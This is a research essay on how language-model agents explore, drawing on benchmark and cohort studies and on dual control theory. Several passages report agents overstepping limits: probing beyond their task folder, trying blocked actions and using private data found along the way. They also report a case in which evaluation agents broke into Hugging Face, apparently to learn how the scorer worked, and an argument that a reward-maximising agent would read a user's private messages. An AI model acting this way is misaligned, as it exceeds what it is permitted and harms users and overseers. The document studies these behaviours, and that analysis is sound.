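Outside bandit problems, agents often ignore useful information they have already found. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, they added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". Three models, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning, each made ten attempts per task.

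| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

"Used" includes merely opening the file. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.5% of attempts and ran the command in 0.5%.

Agents that saw the solution but didn't use it might have suspected a trap or thought that using it was cheating. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning in these runs. It found no case of suspicion, and never more than 5% of agents explicitly preferred their own approach. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of these runs. GLM-4.7 was itself one of the models under test, but the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the supporting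 evidence correct. The written reasoning may still leave things out.

The agents could follow the solution when prompted. When gpt-oss-120b came across the file on Terminal-Bench, a message asking it to reflect on what it had seen raised use of the solution from 37% to 53%. An instruction to run the file raised use to 95%, and the share of solved tasks rose from 56% to 82%.

Here the agent had already run the command that revealed the file, and one more command would have shown its contents, but the agent didn't change its plan. In turn-off and greedy lock-in, by contrast, the agent lacks the data it needs.

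Several changes made the agents more likely to use the solution:

- **More reasoning.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs with a low reasoning setting and 37% with a high one. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting.
- **Fewer tools.** On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file editor to the command line lowered the same model's use of the solution from 17% to 11% while raising the share of solved tasks from 47% to 51%. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around.
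- **Stronger instructions.** An instruction to explore and to investigate every file the agent discovers raised use on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. It also raised the share of solved tasks in the original benchmark, which contains no planted solution, from 40% to 44.5%.

Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, had almost no effect, since more randomness doesn't make an agent pay attention to a file whose name it has just read.

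Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. In the example runs that models learn from, an expert looks for something, finds it and continues, so nothing in the environment conflicts with the plan. Models fine-tuned only on AppWorld solved 44% of AppWorld tasks on the first attempt, compared with 35% for models trained on a broader set of command-line tasks. But over ten attempts, the AppWorld-only models used the planted solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broader group. Three attempts to train the missing behaviour, including one that removed files in the middle of a run and restored them later, didn't increase use of the solution.

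These rates come from three models that were not the strongest available in 2026, and a planted solution is an unusual kind of clue. But the gains on the original benchmark suggest that the agents were also missing ordinary clues.

### Steps that yield no information

An agent that takes many steps without gaining information may also be harder to train. In reinforcement learning for language-model agents, the model attempts a task over several steps, and the algorithm then changes its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Sometimes training collapses and the success rate suddenly falls. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *T²PO* that insufficient exploration causes this. In their account, models keep reasoning after they have stopped gaining information, and repeat failed steps with small variations. These steps add noise to training because the algorithm can't identify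 which steps in a long attempt contributed to the outcome.

Their method monitors how uncertain the model is about each next word. If this uncertainty stops changing while the model is reasoning, the method ends the reasoning and asks for an action. If the average uncertainty over a whole step is almost the same as in the previous step, the method discards the step and has the model generate it again.

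On WebShop, a simulated online store, a small model trained this way succeeded in 81.6% of tasks, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method. Its results varied by 0.4 points across three training runs, while the earlier method's varied by about 8. It also did better in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, with 90.2% against 80.9%.

The results support the method more clearly than the explanation. The model succeeded in 63.7% of WebShop tasks with only the limit on reasoning, and in 73.3% with only the regeneration of steps. An earlier method with neither control reached 73.8%, so only the combination helped. A fixed cap on the length of reasoning, which doesn't measure information, reached 79.2%. The measure is also indirect, because it reflects the model's uncertainty about its own words, not what the environment revealed. An agent that opened ten product pages might be equally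 sure of its wording each time and still learn something new from every page.

### Looking where the task doesn't lead

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, found agents that looked at more than their tasks required. They modeled their study on medical cohort studies, in which researchers follow a group of people and record their habits and illnesses without assigning either. They followed 200 agents built on nine models. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a test environment and kept a notebook from one task to the next.

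The study recorded two behaviours, curiosity and out-of-scope probing. Curiosity meant opening an unneeded file in the task folder after being told which files the task needed. Out-of-scope probing meant going beyond the folder, for example by searching the rest of the system, trying something that the environment blocked, or using private information found along the way. The study scored both from the logs using fixed rules, and a human reviewer agreed with the scores on all 50 tasks in a random sample.

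| Behaviour | Share of the 3,600 tasks | Share of the 200 agents that did it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an unneeded file | 23% | 55% |
| Out-of-scope probing | 18% | 36% |

An agent that had opened an unneeded file earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55) compared with an agent that had never opened one. For example, if an agent that had never opened one had a 15% chance of probing, odds 1.96 times as high would mean a chance of about 26%. The comparison adjusts for the model, the task and the number of commands the agent had already issued.

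This association comes from an observational study, in which the researchers didn't decide which agents would open extra files. A stuck agent may look first inside the folder and then outside it, in which case opening the file doesn't cause the probing. Notes from earlier tasks could also make two agents with the same model behave differently. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could prevent about a quarter of probing events (confidence interval 5% to 38%), but only if the association is causal. An experiment that removed the unneeded files for a random half of the agents would test causation more directly.

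Agents opened unneeded files less often over time, in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve, while out-of-scope probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Their curiosity may have declined because they learned that the extra files were useless, but the study didn't test this.

A minority of the agents did all of the probing. If every agent had probed in each task with the same independent probability of 18%, only about 3% would have completed all 18 tasks without probing. In fact 64% never probed, and the other 72 agents probed in about half of their tasks on average. This looks more like a persistent difference between agents, or between the models they run on, than a decision each agent makes afresh in each task.

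Agents that explore beyond their task can do harm outside a test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### One tradeoff or several habits?

In dual control, a single calculation of present and later costs determines how much a controller probes. If language-model agents made a similar calculation, exploring too little and exploring too much would be opposite errors in the same calculation, and an agent that stopped exploring early in a bandit task would also tend to leave unneeded files alone. The bandit studies and the cohort study tested different agents, so they can't show directly whether this is true.

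Opening a file that the task doesn't call for counts as a success in Engländer and colleagues' study and as a risk factor in Jiang and Colditz's. The main difference is what the file contained and what the agent had been told about it. Whether an agent explores too much therefore depends partly on how valuable the information is and whether the agent has permission to look for it, neither of which can be measured by counting opened files.

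Much of the evidence suggests that the models have separate habits rather than a general tendency to explore too little or too much. They explored more when 100 was subtracted from every reward, which leaves the value of information unchanged. An action's name should matter only as far as it is informative, yet OLMo kept choosing an action called "Highest" that gave the lowest reward. Agents with a file editor opened the planted solution less often, although an editor doesn't make an unread file less useful. The effect of fine-tuning on one kind of task also didn't carry over reliably to another. On SWE-Bench, models used the planted solution in 21% of runs after training on similar repairs and in 15% after training on command-line tasks, although this comparison rests on one training run for each.

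A language model also lacks a reliable estimate of the variance of its own belief, which dual control starts from. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, tried to supply one by asking the model several times to predict each action's reward. Their program adds the average of the answers to their spread and chooses the action with the highest sum, which turns the model into an optimistic bandit algorithm. It did best in movie-recommendation problems where the reward depended on the meaning of text. When the reward was a simple linear function of numbers, a standard algorithm did better. On text-classification tasks, algorithms that read the text as a list of numbers were at least as accurate and cost much less to run.

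The spread of a model's repeated answers is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty because it includes randomness in how the model generates text. More data about an action wouldn't remove this randomness, so an optimistic agent could keep returning to the action, just as a curious agent keeps watching a television that shows random noise.

There is also evidence that different kinds of exploration share a common factor. Instructions to explore made models try more actions in bandits and open more files on the command line, and in the cohort study curiosity and out-of-scope probing tended to occur together. The instruction that worked best on Terminal-Bench, to investigate every file, might therefore also lead some agents to look outside their folder. Engländer and colleagues measured whether agents found the solution, used it and solved the task, so their measures would not detect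 this.

If these are separate habits, correcting one may not correct the other. A summary of past results can stop an agent from abandoning the best button, but it gives the agent no reason to stay inside its folder. Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open. But in Engländer and colleagues' benchmarks, limiting the agent to the files named in the task would also have blocked access to the planted solution.

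## Which assumptions of dual control fail in open-ended worlds?

Dual control of the plant x′ = ax + bu + noise relies on assumptions that often fail for an agent that works on the internet, in an office or with other agents. The controller isn't given the gain b, but it is given almost everything else, including the fact that the response is proportional to the input, how fast the gain can change, and the penalty for every error and input. It can store everything it has learned in two numbers. It learns only by applying inputs, and the plant responds in the same way whether or not the controller is testing it.

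### When every available model is wrong

A Bayesian agent can only divide probability among the models it considers. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, but the agent considers only two success rates, 0.7 and 0.2, and starts with equal odds on each. After 50 successes and 50 failures, the odds in favour of 0.7 are (0.21/0.16)⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1. The agent is almost certain of a false model, and more data will make it more certain. If another action has a known success rate of 0.6, the agent keeps choosing the first one because it expects a rate of 0.7, though the actual rate is 0.5.

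Here the results contradict the favoured model, whereas a decoy correctly predicts everything that a stuck agent sees. The favoured model's success rate of 0.7 would give about 70 successes in 100 trials, give or take 5. But Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other, and 0.2 fits even worse, so the agent still favours 0.7. The agent would notice the problem if it checked its best model directly against the data, but no term in the dual control calculation requires that check.

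The variance in a cautious controller has the same gap. Its update, s²Q/(u²s² + Q), doesn't contain the measured response, so s² shrinks equally after an expected result and a surprising one. Suppose the controller assumes a response of bu, while the true average response is 2u − 0.5u² and the noise variance is 1. Starting from a very vague belief, it applies an input of 1 a hundred times and estimates b as 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For an input of 5, it predicts a response of 7.5, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The true average is −2.5, about nine standard deviations away. The caution term is now too small to restrain large inputs. Little uncertainty about b remains, so the controller also has no reason to probe with larger inputs.

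Learning guarantees for more general agents also require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues explain why an agent based on Thompson sampling learns in any computable world. Its probability for the true world never falls to zero, so it keeps drawing that world from its posterior and acting on it. If the true world isn't among its hypotheses, the agent can't draw it. Leung (2020) notes in *Learning in a Small/Big World* that Leonard Savage, who laid the foundation of Bayesian decision theory, held that the theory doesn't apply in "big worlds", where the environment is complex.

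### Changes that the agent rarely sees

A controller can allow for a drifting gain by widening its belief at every step, but the designer has to specify the size of the drift. Suppose the input stays at 1, the noise variance is 1, and the controller assumes that the gain shifts with a variance of 0.01 per step. The standard deviation of its belief settles at about 0.3. If the gain then jumps from 1 to −1, the estimate takes about seven steps to turn negative. With an assumed variance of 0.0001, it takes about 70. The standard deviation stays constant in both cases, even while the estimate is badly wrong.

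A feature can also be permanent but rarely visible. Suppose a door is open only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t, and tries the door whenever it explores, finds it open only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times on average, even if it runs forever. The first time is certain, because the agent always explores at step 1. There is a 29% chance that it never finds the door open again. If it hasn't learned what is behind the door by step 1,000, the chance that it ever finds the door open again is below 0.2%.

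Exploring more often helps only a little. If the agent explores with probability 1/√t at step t, the expected number of looks rises to 3.4. With probability 1/(1 + log₂ t), it grows without limit, but slowly. In the first million steps, the agent explores about 52,000 times and finds the door open 3.6 times on average. Cohen and colleagues point out that a schedule that decays more slowly can still miss even rarer events. If the door opened only at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, an agent on the logarithmic schedule would find it open about 1.3 times in all, on average.

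An agent that explores for information can do better, because trying the door is informative only when the door is open. It can save its exploration for those steps, much as Klenske and Hennig's dual controller experimented while its position didn't matter. The agent then has to choose when to probe rather than how often. However, this requires a model of when the door opens, so the right model must again be among those the agent considers.

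Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that learning should be treated as adaptation rather than as finding the solution to a task. The older view works for a plant with a constant gain, because a controller that knows the gain has finished learning. In a changing world, an agent's estimates go out of date after it stops testing, even if they were accurate when it stopped.

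### More world than memory

When a controller has one unknown gain, each input u adds u²/Q to the precision of its belief, and it never has to discard what it has learned. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in 2024 for the big world hypothesis, that an agent is usually orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can't represent the best action for every state. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues add that a small agent has to take in, keep and discard the right information.

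Limited memory changes the value of a test. Suppose an agent looks after 100 machines and visits one at random at each step. Testing a machine lowers the agent's reward by 1, and remembering its setting raises the reward by 2 on every later visit. An agent with room for all 100 settings should test every machine once. Now suppose it has room for only ten. If it tests every unfamiliar machine and overwrites its oldest stored setting, it gains 2 on 10% of visits and loses 1 on the rest, an average loss of 0.7 per step. If it tests ten machines, keeps their settings and ignores the other 90, it loses a total of 10 on the tests and then gains an average of 0.2 per step.

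The second agent's refusal to test 90 machines is the better policy, though it could be mistaken for turn-off. The right choice changes again if the machines stand in ten halls and the agent spends 1,000 steps in each. The agent should then discard its notes on entering each hall and test the ten machines there. The machines never change, but the agent keeps learning because its situation does. Leung similarly finds that when a problem is large compared with the learner's memory, the best way to learn differs greatly from Bayes' rule, and even habits such as ignoring correlations can be optimal.

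According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton argue mainly that more computing power doesn't solve the problem because the world becomes more complex at the same time. Better computers allow higher-resolution sensors, whose data are harder to simulate, and make other agents more complex. A simulator can treat a beginner at the board game Go as playing almost at random, but to simulate a game against AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people, it has to reproduce AlphaZero's whole policy.

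The opposing view is Huh and co-authors' platonic representation hypothesis, also from 2024. They observed that as vision and language models grow, their internal representations become more alike, and they proposed that the models are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, a large enough agent could eventually simulate the world well. The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because models could agree on how pumps work in general and still lack the capacity to store every pump's current setting.

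Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, accept the hypothesis but criticize the usual practice of stating it as an explicit limit on the agent's capacity. They consider such limits ad hoc, hard to measure, and an obstacle to the gains from larger models. Instead, they represent the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that can simulate any program. The environment then has more capacity than any agent inside it.

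One paper scores agents by "interactivity", measured in its experiments as how much an agent reduces its prediction error by continuing to learn rather than stopping. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal in this setting. This is partly because the score rewards continued learning, so the result doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary task must keep learning. The experiments also show that more capacity isn't always enough. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

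### What the user wants and permits

The controller knows its cost function, x′² + Uu², which covers both errors and tests, so it can weigh one against the other. An agent working for a person is often unsure of the cost function. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent finds a folder of old logs. Deleting the folder is worth 1 if the user doesn't need the logs, which has a probability of 0.9, and −20 if they do. The average is −1.1, so a cautious agent leaves the folder alone. If a question takes time worth 0.5 to the user, asking first and deleting the folder only if the logs aren't needed is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average.

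Caution and probing still apply when the agent is uncertain about the user's preference instead of the gain. But the agent can't learn the preference by acting. A dual controller observes the next state x′ and uses it to calculate the cost, whereas an agent that deletes a folder of logs sees the same empty space whether or not the user needed them.

Permission is harder to represent in dual control. The user's private messages might also show whether he needs the logs. Reading them would take none of his time, so an agent that optimizes only the task objective values this at 0.9 and prefers it to asking. The designers could add a penalty of 2 for reading messages. But if the benefit and the possible damage were both a hundred times larger and the user were asleep, reading the messages would be worth 90 − 2 = 88, and the agent would read them. A prohibition is supposed to hold however much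 is at stake, but a large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed penalty.

An infinite penalty would stop an agent from knowingly breaking a rule, but an agent is rarely certain what its user forbids. If every action has a one-in-a-million chance of being forbidden, every action has an infinitely negative expected value, and the agent does nothing. This resembles turn-off, and the agent can act only if someone resolves its uncertainty. A limit on the probability of breaking a rule, such as 1%, would let the agent act, but the designers can't work out the right limit from the task.

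Trying an action doesn't resolve the doubt about permission either. If an agent opens a folder outside its task and nothing blocks it, it learns that the system allows this, but not whether the user does. Such probing produces information, so a dual controller would do it whenever the loss in task performance was small enough. Abel and colleagues list the idea that every goal amounts to maximizing a reward signal as one of their three dogmas, and permission is a good example of why someone might doubt it.

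### Learning without acting

In the plant, an input of zero gives no information. Turn-off is possible because the controller learns only by acting, but an agent that can read may learn without acting. Suppose the controller's belief about the gain of an unlabelled valve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The cautious input is zero, so the controller learns nothing. Now suppose it reads in a manual that the valve heats, which means the gain is positive. The belief then has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.18. With a = 1 and U = 0, the cautious input becomes −1.13x, which removes 64% of the expected squared error apart from noise. The controller now acts and learns without any probing.

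Written sources can share the same error. In the plant, the noise in each measurement is independent, so ten measurements are better than one. If ten web pages copy the same wrong figure, an agent that treats them as independent cuts its estimated variance to a tenth but learns nothing beyond the first page. Reading more copies would only make it more confident, so it may have to test the figure by acting. Probing therefore remains useful for checking what the agent has read.

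Simulation can reduce the number of real trials, but it can reveal only what its makers or its data have put into it. If a simulator sets a valve's gain to 0.5, a thousand simulated pushes will give an estimate of 0.5, whatever the real gain is. Building the simulator from the valve's engineering drawings adds information, because the drawings describe the real valve. A simulator learned from data can be wrong in the same ways as any other learned world model.

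Sutton and Javed discuss the limits of simulation in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The interviewer objects that several self-driving car companies have successfully trained mainly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to compare the simulator with the real world and correct it repeatedly. He proposes that the agent build its own simulator from experience and correct it by continuing to learn. Sutton adds that a simulation can't show what is going on in another person's mind, or how the motors of a particular robot will wear. Their argument is about simulation in general and doesn't show that simulation is a poor source of information for a well-understood task such as driving.

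In one experiment, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* compares PEARL, an agent that starts without data, with an agent trained beforehand. PEARL controlled heating and ventilation in three simulated buildings after three hours of deliberate experiments. The table compares its annual emissions with those of the pre-trained agent and a rule-based controller.

| Building | PEARL compared with fixed rules | Pre-trained agent compared with PEARL |
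|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use facility | 31% lower | 3% lower |
| Office | 9% higher | 23% lower |
| Seminar centre | 1% higher | 1% lower |

Earlier training helped a lot in the office but very little in the other two buildings. Probing wasn't clearly decisive either. After three hours, PEARL controlled the mixed-use building well, but its experiments made its model noticeably more accurate than an untrained network only after 72 hours.

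### Plants that react to being tested

Unlike a valve, people and other agents may respond to the test itself, in which case probing only gives information about their behaviour under test. Suppose a contractor succeeds on 90% of jobs during a trial period and 60% afterwards. After hundreds of trial jobs, an agent's estimate could have almost no variance and still be wrong about the later success rate. If the agent then signs a long contract and rejects another contractor who always succeeds on 75% of jobs, it loses an average of 0.15 successes per job. Similarly, a shop that tests low prices may teach its customers to wait for the next discount, which changes the demand it is trying to measure.

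*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested language models with peers that don't react. A model passed each of 50 arithmetic questions to either peer A, which answered correctly with probability 0.6, or peer B, with probability 0.5. Before each choice, it saw both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might need more. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose one peer almost every time, often the worse one. GPT-5, the newest, explored somewhat more than the others. The models still favoured one peer heavily when the two were equally good.

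In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B and peer success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, Choi and colleagues counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who did the exploration arithmetic | Runs locked in to the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary prompt) | 50% |
| The model, using the UCB formula from its prompt | 23% |
| A calculator, with the model choosing from its scores | 0% |
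| The UCB algorithm, without the model | 0% |

The model could act on a score for exploration, but it couldn't calculate one reliably.

Choi and colleagues then let agents consult each other and revise their answers in each of several rounds, so the peers changed during the test. In a group of four different models, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. In another experiment, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different passage, and only some of the passages helped answer the question. The table gives the share of correct answers after five rounds. MACE, the method Choi and colleagues propose, predicts how useful each peer will be and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

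| How agents chose a peer | First 300 questions | Next 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 31.3% | 26.9% |
| At random | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Always the same neighbour | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| The model's own choice | 22.6% | 24.3% |

MACE learned during the first 300 questions and then kept its settings fixed. Its lead over the next best method was about four points at first and two later, which is reasonable but not strong evidence that agents should explore one another more. MACE also learns from scores based on the correct answers, which agents seldom have outside a test.

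Choi and colleagues also proved that a greedy agent's regret can grow in proportion to time, while MACE's grows at most slightly faster than √T over T rounds. But the greedy result concerns peers that never change, and the MACE result assumes a fixed linear relation between a peer's features and its usefulness. Neither result covers a peer that performs better because it recognizes a test.

Modelling such a peer leads to a regress, since the peer may also be modelling the agent. Meulemans and colleagues call consistent mutual prediction a central problem in multi-agent learning. They also point out that agents built from the same base model tend to behave alike, so an agent's own choice is evidence about what the others will do. In dual control, by contrast, the controller learns nothing from choosing an input until the plant responds.

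### Could a larger belief cover all of this?

A defender of dual control can reply that the theory still covers all these cases. In the Bayes-adaptive formulation, the agent's belief can include unknown model structures, sudden changes, the user's preferences and the policies of other agents. The agent can also treat asking the user a question or reading a manual as an action that yields information. Caution and probing then follow from the same calculation as before.

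Meulemans and colleagues give this reply its strongest mathematical support. If the agent's list of possible universes contains the true one, including the agent itself and everyone else in it, its predictions converge to the truth, even if the world is neither stationary nor ergodic. Economists call this condition a "grain of truth". The predictions converge because the agent's overall prediction gives each outcome at least w times its true probability, where w is the prior probability of the true universe. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent can lose at most 1,000 bits of predictive accuracy over its whole life.

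The condition is hard to satisfy because a universe that contains the agent also contains the agent's beliefs. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains that an agent larger than its environment can model every possible environment, but an agent inside its environment would need a model of itself as big as itself. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that satisfy the condition for all computable universes, but no computer can run them. Even an agent that predicts accurately may never test what it has neglected, as with AIXI under the dogmatic prior.

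A practical agent's belief has to fit in a computer's memory. Ten yes-or-no questions about what a user permits have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a full belief about them takes 1,023 numbers. With two models of the plant, three of the user's preferences and five of a peer's behaviour, the agent would need 30 such beliefs, one for each combination of models. Designers therefore leave out some possibilities, which again have zero probability.

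A broad fallback hypothesis can cover some of the possibilities that the agent's other hypotheses leave out. In the example with success rates of 0.7 and 0.2, suppose the agent also gives 5% of its belief to "some other rate", spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 50 successes and 50 failures, the fallback is about 80 times as probable as the 0.7 model. The agent now estimates a rate close to 0.5 and switches to the action that yields 0.6. The fallback takes almost no computation, but it works here only because the surprise was an unexpected rate. If the uncertain action always succeeded in the morning and always failed in the afternoon, equal numbers of morning and afternoon trials would also produce an estimate of about 0.5. The agent would then take the other action all day, although the uncertain one never fails in the morning.
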